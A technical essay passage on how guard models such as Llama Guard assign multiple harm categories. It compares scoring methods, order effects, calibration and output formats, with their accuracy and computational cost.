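|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| unsafe: S1 | 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.55 | 0.297 |
| unsafe: S1,S7 | 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.45 | 0.243 |
| unsafe: S7 | 0.90 × 0.35 × 0.60 | 0.189 |
| unsafe: S7,S1 | 0.90 × 0.35 × 0.40 | 0.126 |
| unsafe: S2 | 0.90 × 0.05 | 0.045 |

Greedy decoding writes "S1" and stops. Praharaj and Kasundra compare three ways of scoring a category:

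- The *conditional* probability is the probability of the category's token at the step where the model writes it. For S1, this is 0.60.
- The *joint* probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens up to and including that one. For S1, this is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54.
- The *marginal* probability adds up all the outputs that contain the category, wherever it appears. For S1, this is 0.297 + 0.243 + 0.126 = 0.666.

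S7 has no conditional or joint score because it isn't in the greedy output. Its marginal probability is 0.243 + 0.189 + 0.126 = 0.558, so a threshold of one half would report both harms. "S1 and S7" is the most probable set, with a total probability of 0.369 over its two orders.

The conditional and joint scores would also be misleading if the model had written "S1,S7". The conditional score for S7 would be 1, because S7 always follows the comma in this example, and it would not reflect how likely the model was to stop after S1. The joint score would be only 0.243, because uncertainty about S1 would lower the score for S7.

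The two scores can be almost the same. In ctdfuji's thread *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, a user posted Llama Guard 2's token probabilities for a chatbot reply that told someone feeling low to get drunk. The model wrote "unsafe" with probability 0.9747 and then "S2", with 0.7283 for the "2". The conditional score is therefore 0.728 and the joint score 0.709. The other 27% at the last step went to tokens that the post doesn't show and neither score uses.

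Another method compares the categories only with each other. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) multiplies the token probabilities for each possible answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. This works for "safe" and "unsafe", which are mutually exclusive. It would be a mistake for harm categories, because two categories could never both score above one half, even for a message that clearly contains both harms.

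### How the search works

Adding up every possible output would take far too long, so Praharaj and Kasundra search only the more probable ones. Their algorithm starts from the prompt and repeats these steps:

1. It computes the probabilities for the next token and keeps the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of about 0.99.
2. It adds each of these tokens to the text in turn. If the text now ends with a category code, it adds the probability of the whole path to that category's score.
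3. It continues from each new text in the same way, following one path to its end before it tries the next.

A path ends at the end marker, at a maximum number of tokens, or when its probability falls below 0.0000001. Praharaj and Kasundra don't give the maximum, which limits how many categories a path can include. In Llama Guard's format, the search needs seven tokens to reach a second category and ten to reach a third.

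Two further rules save time. If the end marker has a probability above 0.7, the search skips the remaining candidates at that step. If the end marker is among the candidates but does not exceed 0.7, the search stops at "the third token", which apparently means the third candidate.

The 0.7 rule can remove the information the search is meant to recover. Suppose the model in the example stopped after S1 with probability 0.75 instead of 0.55. The marginal probability of S7 would then be 0.45, including 0.135 from "S1,S7". A search that considers the most probable candidate first would stop at the end marker, never reach "S1,S7" and give S7 a score of 0.315.

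The 0.99 limit has a similar effect on the verdict. If "safe" has a probability of 0.995, the search drops "unsafe" and every category scores exactly zero. This doesn't matter for most messages, but an operator who wants to catch faint signs of a rare, severe harm would need a higher limit.

### What the scores gained

Praharaj and Kasundra tested the scores on about 2,300 synthetic texts, each written to violate two or three categories. Three language models labelled each text, and it stayed in the dataset only if at least two agreed with the intended categories. Each category had between 229 and 491 texts. The second test used BeaverTails, the labelled question-answer pairs mentioned earlier.

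| Model | Score | F1, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | F1, BeaverTails | AUROC, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | Greedy list | 0.644 | – | 0.430 | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | Conditional | 0.644 | 0.756 | 0.430 | 0.649 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Marginal | 0.658 | 0.824 | 0.442 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Greedy list | 0.701 | – | 0.418 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | Conditional | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.418 | 0.640 |
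| Llama Guard 3 | Marginal | 0.768 | 0.906 | 0.449 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Greedy list | 0.697 | – | 0.373 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Conditional | 0.704 | 0.876 | 0.376 | 0.677 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Marginal | 0.738 | 0.934 | 0.424 | 0.809 |

The marginal score was the best of the three for every model on both datasets. For the two guard models, the joint score was within 0.002 of the conditional score on every measure. Multiplying the probabilities along the greedy path therefore made almost no difference, and the marginal score's gain must have come from the other paths. Llama Guard 3 had information about the correct categories that its greedy list left out.

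The gain in AUROC looks larger than the gain in F1 partly because AUROC measures ranking, which can improve even when no decision changes. If every category missing from the list gets the same low score, a category the model nearly listed ties with one it gave almost no probability. The marginal score breaks these ties, which improves the ranking.

The gains in F1, which is closer to what an operator would notice, were modest, at 0.067 and 0.031 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.014 and 0.012 for Llama Guard 2. Even these could be somewhat overstated. Praharaj and Kasundra don't say which threshold they used to turn marginal scores into decisions, and a threshold chosen on the test data would exaggerate the benefit. Every synthetic text also had at least two harms, which favours any method that reports more categories than a list that stops early. The synthetic test contained no safe texts, so it couldn't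 measure how many false alarms the extra categories would cause.

The labels are another weakness. Requiring language models to agree on them probably removed many ambiguous texts, where order is most likely to matter. Praharaj and Kasundra wrote their own test because no public benchmark matched Llama Guard's taxonomy, so mismatched categories may partly explain the low scores on BeaverTails. The synthetic texts followed the Llama Guard 3 taxonomy, but Meta lists only 11 categories for Llama Guard 2 and gives Privacy the code S6. This mismatch might also have lowered Llama Guard 2's scores.

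### Which order effects remain?

The marginal score corrects for greedy choices and for the way a model sorts its lists. In the earlier example, where the model always writes A before B, B came first with probability 0.29. The marginal score adds the 0.25 probability of the list "A,B", which gives the correct probability for B of 0.54.

It cannot correct the model's own probabilities. If writing S1 makes the model too likely to stop, the score for S7 will be too low. In the extreme case, the model has learned to write only one code, as the original Llama Guard's training data would have taught it. Even if such a model gave the message about Sam Reed a 98% probability of being unsafe, it might split that probability evenly between S1 and S7. Both would then score 0.49 and fall below a threshold of 0.5, although both clearly apply.

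The search also doesn't remove the effect of prompt order, because it uses one prompt with the categories in one order. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) found a position effect even when no answer came before another. Kumar used diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens, and hid the yes/no answers for all the labels at once. The alphabetically first label still got a "yes" for 99.4% of the comments in GoEmotions. A guard model should do far better, because these models had no training on the task and the format was unfamiliar to them, but the example shows that removing output order is not enough to remove order dependence.

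### Averaging over prompt orders

The obvious way to correct for prompt order is to run the guard model with the taxonomy in several orders and average the results. An operator can do this even with a guard model that returns only text, by counting how often each category appears.

The cost depends on the number of forward passes, each of which computes the probabilities for one next token. A greedy answer of "unsafe" and "S1" takes five passes, including the end marker. The search takes 14 in the example, one for each unfinished text that it reaches. If the answer has five tokens in every order, the costs are:

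| Method | Prompts | Forward passes | Output order | Prompt order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy list | 1 | 5 | Affects result | Affects result |
| Marginal search | 1 | 14 | Summed over | Affects result |
| Greedy lists, 4 prompt orders | 4 | 20 | Partly averaged | Partly averaged |
| Greedy lists, 14 prompt orders | 14 | 70 | Partly averaged | Each category in each position once |
| Marginal search, 4 prompt orders | 4 | 56 | Summed over | Partly averaged |

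Averaging greedy lists corrects for output order only if the model tends to follow the order of the prompt. For longer or less certain answers, the search would need more than 14 passes. With 14 categories, there are 2,380 possible lists of one to three codes, though most would be too improbable to be worth following.

The number of passes can be a poor guide to the total computation, because processing a long prompt takes much more computation than adding one token. The published algorithm passes the whole text to the model at each step. Unless the software stores its work on the prompt, the search in the example processes the prompt 14 times and takes much more computation than averaging over four orders. With storage, the search processes the prompt only once and will often take less computation than averaging. Storage helps averaging too. Llama Guard's taxonomy comes before the conversation,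 so the software could process the taxonomy once in each of the four orders and reuse that work for every message.

Averaging over two orders is probably not enough. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten models to rate the sentiment of film reviews from 1 to 5. Reversing the scale, so that 1 meant "very positive", changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the answers. They also tested several corrections, including averaging over the two label orders, and concluded that the corrections were not reliable. The models chose one rating per review, so the result may not apply to models that list several harms.

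Reversing a taxonomy hardly moves the categories in the middle. In a list of 14, Privacy goes from seventh place to eighth. Four rotated lists that start with S1, S5, S8 and S12 put it seventh, third, fourteenth and tenth. I would start with four such orders, since judges got about two-thirds of the benefit of ten orders from three. I would then check on a sample of messages whether adding more orders changes the answers.

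### Does a score of 0.56 mean 56%?

To set thresholds, an operator needs scores that are well calibrated as well as free of order effects. Praharaj and Kasundra didn't test calibration. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

I found no later test of calibration for the separate categories in a guard model's list, but tests of the overall verdict give reason for caution. Most use the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guard models it tested, but that their confidence was less reliable. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had an error of 0.030 on harmful texts but 0.730 on harmless ones, because it flagged too many of the harmless ones with high confidence.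 For every model in that test, asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 gave better calibration than token probabilities did.

Reasoning before the verdict can make the probabilities almost useless. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard model that writes only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only model had a calibration error of 4.3%, which simple rescaling reduced to 1.5%. For the reasoning model, 99.8% of the scores were practically zero or one. If the category probabilities were equally extreme, a marginal search would find almost nothing outside the greedy list. The search would also cover only lists that follow one piece of reasoning, because summing over every possible one is impractical.

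Each category's scores need a separate check because pooling labels can hide errors in opposite directions, as Henning and colleagues show. Ordinary calibration error can also hide errors in rare categories. Suppose a guard model correctly gives 9,980 messages a suicide score of zero and gives the other 20 a score of 0.9, but only 10 of those 20 are about suicide. The ordinary calibration error is only 0.0008. Henning and colleagues propose giving equal weight to the cases where the model predicts the label and the cases where it doesn't, which raises the error to 0.2.

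They used this measure on the token probabilities of Llama 3.3 70B when it listed the topics of news stories. The average error per topic was 22.0 percentage points with no examples in the prompt and 8.0 with similar labelled stories as examples, so adding examples may be worth trying before more complicated corrections.

With labelled data, an operator can also choose a separate threshold for each category. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that does this to catch more high-risk harms and raise fewer false alarms in other categories. Kumar's analysis implies that if missing a suicide message is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.1, if the scores are well calibrated. *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach* (2025) instead uses held-out examples to control the error rate for toxic comments, and lets the classifier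 abstain when it is uncertain.

A developer could also train a guard model to be less confident when its answer depends on presentation. *UniGuard* (2026) puts the same case into several formats and trains the model's confidence to match its average probability of giving the correct verdict across those formats. A developer could apply this to order dependence by using reordered taxonomies as the formats and categories instead of verdicts.

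## Which output formats avoid the dependence, and what do they cost?

Someone building a monitor can avoid most order effects by asking about each category in a separate call, with only that category's description in the prompt. This can cost several times as much as a single call that lists every category, and it discards information about which harms occur together. Other formats are cheaper but remove fewer order effects.

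The table compares five formats for a taxonomy of 14 categories. The costs are based on 50 tokens of instructions, 70 tokens per category description and a 100-token message.

| Format | What can still matter | Information about harms that occur together | Tokens to read | Passes in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free list | Prompt order, codes, output order | Kept, but spread over several orderings | 1,130 | 5 for one harm, 8 for two |
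| Form with a yes or no for every category | Prompt order, codes, output order | Kept | About 1,200 | 14 |
| Separate call for each category | None of these | Lost | 3,080 | 1, if all 14 calls run at once |
| One token scored over all categories | Prompt order, codes | Mostly lost | 1,130 | 1 |
| Parallel scores from an encoder | Prompt order | Lost | 1,130 | 1, usually of a much smaller model |

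### A yes or no for every category

In a form, the model answers "yes" or "no" for every category. It cannot end the list early, so it always reaches Privacy. Every "no" also comes with a probability. The output is always well formed, which isn't true of free lists. *ThinkGuard* (2025) gives examples in which Llama Guard 2 added repeated and conflicting labels to its answer.

Software that uses the probabilities has to read them where the model's answer begins. WildGuard, a guard model that gives only yes/no judgements, writes "Harmful request:" before its answer. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) points out that a program reading WildGuard's first token would score a label that has almost no probability at that position. A simple safeguard is to add the probabilities of "yes" and "no" where each field's answer should begin and treat any total well below 1 as a format failure.

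A form is a classifier chain in which one language model acts as every classifier, so output order still matters. Suppose a message certainly breaks exactly one of three overlapping rules, with probabilities of 0.36 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.31 for C. If the form starts with A, the model outputs "no" for A. That raises the probability of B to 0.33 / 0.64 = 0.52, so the model outputs "yes" for B. If the form starts with B, the model outputs "no" for B and then "yes" for A, at 0.36 / 0.67 = 0.54. The model correctly reports a violation in both orders, but the category it reports depends on the order. Separate calls would report no category in either order, because each probability is below one half.

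The earlier answers can also mislead a model that isn't used to the format. Kumar had the diffusion language model LLaDA answer a separate question about each label, then reconsider each one with the answers to the others in the prompt. Two rounds of this lowered micro-F1 from 26.8 to 19.8 on GoEmotions and from 60.7 to 47.5 on Reuters-21578, a set of news stories with 20 topics. LLaDA wasn't trained for this task, so a guard model trained on completed forms should do better. But most answers in a harm form are "no", and a long run of them might make another "no" more likely. Moving a category that clearly applies from the top of the form to the bottom could test this.

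### Hiding all the answers at once

A form can depend on order even if no answer comes before another. Kumar showed this by hiding all the answers at once, so LLaDA computed the probability of "yes" for every label in a single pass.

"Admiration" came out positive for 99.4% of the GoEmotions comments, though it applies to only about 5% of them. On Reuters, the first label came out positive for every story. When Kumar reordered the labels, the problem moved to whichever label was now first, so the cause was the label's position, not the label itself.

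Kumar's explanation is that LLaDA's training rarely included long rows of hidden answers. If so, a model trained on such rows might not have the problem.

Separate questions removed the problem. For each label, the prompt contained the text, the question "Does this document express" followed by the label, and one hidden answer. The table gives micro-F1 and macro-F1 for the version of LLaDA without instruction training:

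| Format | GoEmotions, micro | GoEmotions, macro | Reuters, micro | Reuters, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers in one prompt | 17.2 | 8.9 | 41.6 | 10.9 |
| Same, averaged over 2 orders | 7.6 | 6.7 | 19.1 | 19.3 |
| Same, averaged over 4 orders | 15.6 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 20.9 |
| Separate question for each label | 19.9 | 15.1 | 40.6 | 38.2 |

On Reuters, asking about each label in a separate question raised macro-F1 from 10.9 to 38.2 but slightly lowered micro-F1. The first label was "earn", for company earnings, which applies to about 40% of the stories. Always answering "yes" to such a common label lowers micro-F1 only a little, so an operator who looked only at that score could have missed the fault.

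Position may not explain the whole gain, because separate questions also shorten the prompt, remove the other labels and replace the instructions with a simpler question. Averaging over four orders kept the original prompt and gave just over a third of the gain in macro-F1, although four orders are too few to put each of 20 labels in every position. Averaging over two orders made three of the four scores worse.

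### What the invariance theorem covers

Kumar proves that separate questions make the set of reported labels independent of label order. Let *x* be the text and λᵢ the *i*th category. The software builds a prompt ψ(*x*, λᵢ) from the text and that one category, and a fixed procedure *F* turns the prompt into a score:

*u*ᵢ(*x*) = *F*(ψ(*x*, λᵢ))

The software reports category *i* if its score passes that category's threshold. The theorem is that reordering the taxonomy cannot change the set of reported categories if each category keeps its own threshold. This holds because the formula doesn't use the category's position, so reordering only changes the sequence in which the software makes the same calls.

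This holds for any model, including Llama Guard, but the conditions are easy to break. If every call contains the whole taxonomy but asks about only one category, the prompt depends on the order again. The procedure must also be deterministic, and it may not be if the model runs on a provider's servers.

Some categories, such as "Other", cannot have a prompt of their own because whether they are correct depends on what else is on the list. For example, when Ghosh and colleagues trained their models with a prompt that listed only the 12 core AEGIS2.0 categories, they changed the finer categories in the training answers to "Other". For a category like this, either the prompt must include the other descriptions in a fixed order, or the software can prompt the model about only the named categories and assign "Other" when the message is unsafe but none of them applies.

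The theorem also doesn't cover the wording of the question, which can affect scores a great deal. On Reuters, Kumar changed the question for the instruction-trained version of LLaDA from whether the article "expresses" a topic to whether that topic is its main one. Averaged over three samples of 200 labelled examples used to set the thresholds, micro-F1 rose from 62.8 to 78.1, while macro-F1 stayed at about 66. On a set of toxic comments with six labels, changing "expresses" to "contains" raised micro-F1 from 37.9 to 45.1.

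### The price of separate calls

With the short message in the first table, 14 separate calls process 2.7 times as many tokens as a list. The ratio grows with the length of the conversation because each call processes the conversation again. For a conversation of 2,000 tokens, a list requires 3,030 tokens and separate calls require 29,680, almost ten times as many. If the conversation comes first in the prompt, the software can process it once and reuse that work for every question, which reduces the total for separate calls to 3,680. However, a guard model trained on prompts that put the category first may do worse with this arrangement.

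Rao and Callison-Burch report that judging each criterion in its own request multiplies the cost of a language-model judge by far less than the number of criteria. One likely reason is that their judges write an explanation for each criterion whether the criteria are judged together or separately, and providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

An operator can use Llama Guard this way by supplying a taxonomy with a single category and reading the verdict, as Inan and colleagues did to score individual categories. But the model may answer "unsafe" because of a harm that isn't in the taxonomy. The guard model that Sadhu and colleagues tested often did this after they removed the rule that a text broke. If Llama Guard behaves similarly, the threat in the message about Sam Reed could produce an "unsafe" for Privacy, Self-Harm and several other categories. Before relying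 on separate calls, an operator should test each one on texts that contain only other harms.

Separate calls also don't give the probability that a message is unsafe. The vague message about Sam Reed has a probability of 0.56 for Violent Crimes and 0.54 for Privacy. The probability of at least one harm could then be anywhere from 0.56, if privacy violations occur only together with violent crimes, to 1, if every message contains at least one of them. In the example it is 0.85. A fifteenth call for the verdict gives this probability, although it may occasionally return "unsafe" when no category passes its threshold.

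Avoiding order dependence is a stronger reason to use separate calls than improving accuracy. As earlier sections described, asking separate questions raised Llama 3's accuracy on one data set, lowered it on another, and made little difference for most language-model judges.

### One token for all categories

*Koa-decision* describes a method that avoids a written sequence and takes less computation. It gives each category a reserved token that never occurs in ordinary text, and the prompt lists the categories with their tokens. The model outputs one token, and the software compares only the probabilities of the tokens in use. Training randomly reassigns the tokens to categories for each example, so the model has to rely on the category descriptions.

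In one test, a model classified video dialogues into 30 types of intention, such as complaining or apologising. Its accuracy was 62.7% with the original assignment of codes to types and averaged 61.6% over ten random assignments, ranging from 59.2% to 63.4%. This is good evidence that the model uses the descriptions. But the test varied the codes, not the prompt order, and measured only average accuracy.

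The method is fast because it always generates a single token. On 587 requests to a company's conversational agent, a version of Koa-decision was 85.5% accurate and took a median of 0.53 seconds. The most accurate general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 87.7% and took about three times as long. Koa-decision's median time was nearly the same on tasks with two labels as on this one.

In all these tests, exactly one label was correct. For multi-label tasks, *Koa-decision* proposes training the model to spread its probability over all the correct tokens, but it reports no results for this method and doesn't explain how the software should choose the set of labels.

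The choice is difficult because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the training target divides the probability equally between the correct categories. A message that certainly contains both a threat and an address then gets 0.5 for each category. A message that contains only one harm gets the same scores if annotators are evenly split between calling it a threat and calling it a privacy violation. The privacy team should certainly see the first message, but its scores are the same as the second message's.

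### Parallel scores from an encoder

An encoder reads the whole input at once, so each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, and it produces scores instead of text. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model built from a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder. Its input begins with the category names, each after a special marker, and ends with the text to check. After one pass, a small classifier turns the internal state at each marker into a score *s*, and the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns *s* into a probability. Each category has its own sigmoid, so two categories can both have probabilities close to 1.

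GLiGuard came close to much larger guard models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on the safe-or-unsafe verdict. Its average F1 was 87.7 on prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best model tested, and 82.7 on replies, compared with 84.1.

It was also up to 16 times as fast as Qwen3Guard-8B, processing 133 texts a second compared with 8.2 when each model received four texts at a time. For a single text of 1,024 tokens, the gap was smaller, with response times of 73 and 486 milliseconds. An operator with well-tuned software might see a smaller gap. In the same test, Qwen3Guard-4B processed only about 2.3 texts a second however many it received at once, and was mostly slower than the 8B model, so something other than model size was limiting it. ShieldGemma-27B, which writes only "yes" or "no", was faster than both Qwen3Guard models, which shows how much time even their short written answers take.

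These scores are little evidence of how accurately GLiGuard assigns categories. Zaratiana and colleagues report no category accuracy, and they got the training labels by asking GPT-4.1 to choose one of 14 categories for each unsafe text. GLiGuard can report several harms, but it was trained on data that labels each unsafe text with only one, much as Llama Guard was.

The message about Sam Reed shows the likely effect. In this taxonomy it belongs under Violence & Weapons, under PII Exposure, which covers addresses, and arguably under Privacy Violation, which covers doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Suppose GPT-4.1 would choose these categories for similar messages 45%, 30% and 25% of the time. A model that learned those choices perfectly would give the categories matching probabilities, all below GLiGuard's threshold of 0.5. GLiGuard's software would then fall back on the most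 probable category and report only violence, omitting the address even though the model doesn't generate categories in sequence.

Prompt order can still matter, because all the category names share one input and the state at each marker depends on the others. Zaratiana and colleagues shuffled the names at every training step to prevent a preference for particular positions. They don't report testing a finished model with the names reordered, so it isn't known how well the shuffling worked.

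Decision models, such as Jev, also give parallel scores. They accept several questions about a text in one request and return a probability for each answer. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev was correct 81.0% and 77.1% of the time on the two sets with only yes/no criteria. Three language models that judged one criterion per call scored between 76.1% and 79.2% on the first set and between 70.4% and 79.6% on the second. Over all nine sets, the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev. Jev is known to be sensitive to the order of answer options, which is a reason to test whether the order of the questions affects it too.

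Writing a list of labels can be more accurate than scoring them in parallel. In Kumar's comparison of models trained on each task, a T5 model that wrote lists had a micro-F1 of 93.0 on Reuters, while RoBERTa, an encoder with a sigmoid for each label, had 89.4. On GoEmotions, T5 had 57.1 and RoBERTa 43.3. T5 had an extra round of training, which may account for some of the difference. Kumar could not compare the formats on the other four data sets because T5's software crashed while generating the lists.

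### The position of the harm in the text

Guard models can also be sensitive to where the harmful words appear in a message. This problem is separate from category order, and changing the output format may not fix it.

*Safety Reconstructed* tested this by placing a harmful phrase at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and adding increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several guard models that generate their verdict became much less accurate when the phrase came early in a long prompt. For example, such a model might miss a threat in the opening line of a long complaint about a neighbour. The paper only plots scores relative to each model's best, so readers can see which models got worse but not which was most accurate at a given length.

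LLaDA-Guard, the model that *Safety Reconstructed* introduces, stayed close to its best score wherever the phrase appeared. It hides parts of the message and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the message is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The assumption that gives the better reconstruction becomes the verdict, so the model doesn't have to generate one. With three random samples of hidden words for each assumption, this takes six passes. LLaDA-Guard doesn't report categories, and comparing "applies" with "does not apply" for each of 14 categories in the same way would take 84 passes.

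A related experiment gives some support for asking separate questions. Each guard model was asked to judge only the reply, and the same safe reply was shown after a safe prompt and after an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies called unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It rose by less than one point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use different instructions for prompts and replies.

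### Verdict first or categories first?

Guard models that write lists usually put the verdict first. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that checks a reply while the main model is still writing it. The guard model outputs "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", then the risk level and violated categories, so the software can stop the reply without waiting for the details.

With this arrangement, the verdict also doesn't depend on the order in which the model lists the categories. But if the model wrongly outputs "safe", the answer ends there and the operator learns nothing about the individual categories.

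If the categories come first, software can compute the verdict by marking a message unsafe whenever at least one category applies. Any order effect in the categories can then change the verdict. False alarms also add up across categories. If a model wrongly reports each of 14 categories on 1% of safe messages, and these errors are independent, the software will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 13% of safe messages.

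GLiGuard combines the two approaches. It has a separate score for the verdict, but its software changes "safe" to "unsafe" if the model predicts any harm category. Compared with using the verdict score alone, this raised F1 by 3.2 and 4.3 points on two benchmarks of mostly clearly harmful prompts, but lowered it by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation set, where it caused more false alarms on borderline texts. Average F1 over five prompt benchmarks rose by 0.7 points, and the average for replies did not change.

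No published experiment appears to compare verdict-first and categories-first output in one guard model with everything else held the same. The closest evidence is a study by Choo and Hong, in which models reported far more topics when they listed all of them before choosing the main one. Writing categories first might similarly reduce omissions in a guard model but cause more false alarms. Verdict-first output is the safer choice for an operator who mainly blocks messages.

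### Reasoning before the labels

A guard model that writes out its reasoning can mention both the threat and the address before it outputs a category code. Leaving out S7 would then contradict the explanation. But the reasoning is also written in order, and it may end once it has identified one serious harm.

The tests by Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning reduces order dependence but doesn't remove it. An explanation of 200 tokens also takes about 200 extra passes, compared with eight for a plain answer with two categories. As described earlier, reasoning can also push the probabilities so close to zero or one that they are useless for setting thresholds.

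An explanation generated after the verdict, as in SentGuard, can help a human reviewer but cannot change it. An operator who wants reasoning to improve the verdict has to have the model generate the reasoning first.

Training on lists in random order is a weaker remedy, because the model still writes each category after the earlier ones and may end its list sooner. Shuffling the categories in the input, as Zaratiana and colleagues did, avoids this drawback when the model outputs parallel scores. Each category's correct score is the same in every order, so training never penalises a correct category for its position.

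### Choosing a format for each use

An operator can combine formats. A guard model could write an ordinary list for all 14 categories and answer a separate question about each of the two most urgent ones, such as suicide and child exploitation. An omission from the list would then no longer matter for those two categories. With the short message from the first table, the combination would take 1,570 tokens, 39% more than the list alone.

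| Use | Suitable format | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking on the verdict | Verdict first, with the categories after it or left out | Whether the verdict changes with prompt order |
| Routing by category | Separate calls, or parallel scores if the volume is high | Whether each category's threshold works on texts with two harms |
| Escalating rare, severe harms | A list, plus a separate call for each severe category | Whether other harms trigger the separate calls |
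| Category statistics | Separate calls on a random sample of messages | Whether the wording of the questions has changed |
| Screening very large volumes | An encoder with a sigmoid for each category | Whether the training data label every harm in a text |
| Policies with exceptions between rules | One call with the whole policy, with reasoning before the answer | Whether the list of broken rules changes with prompt order |
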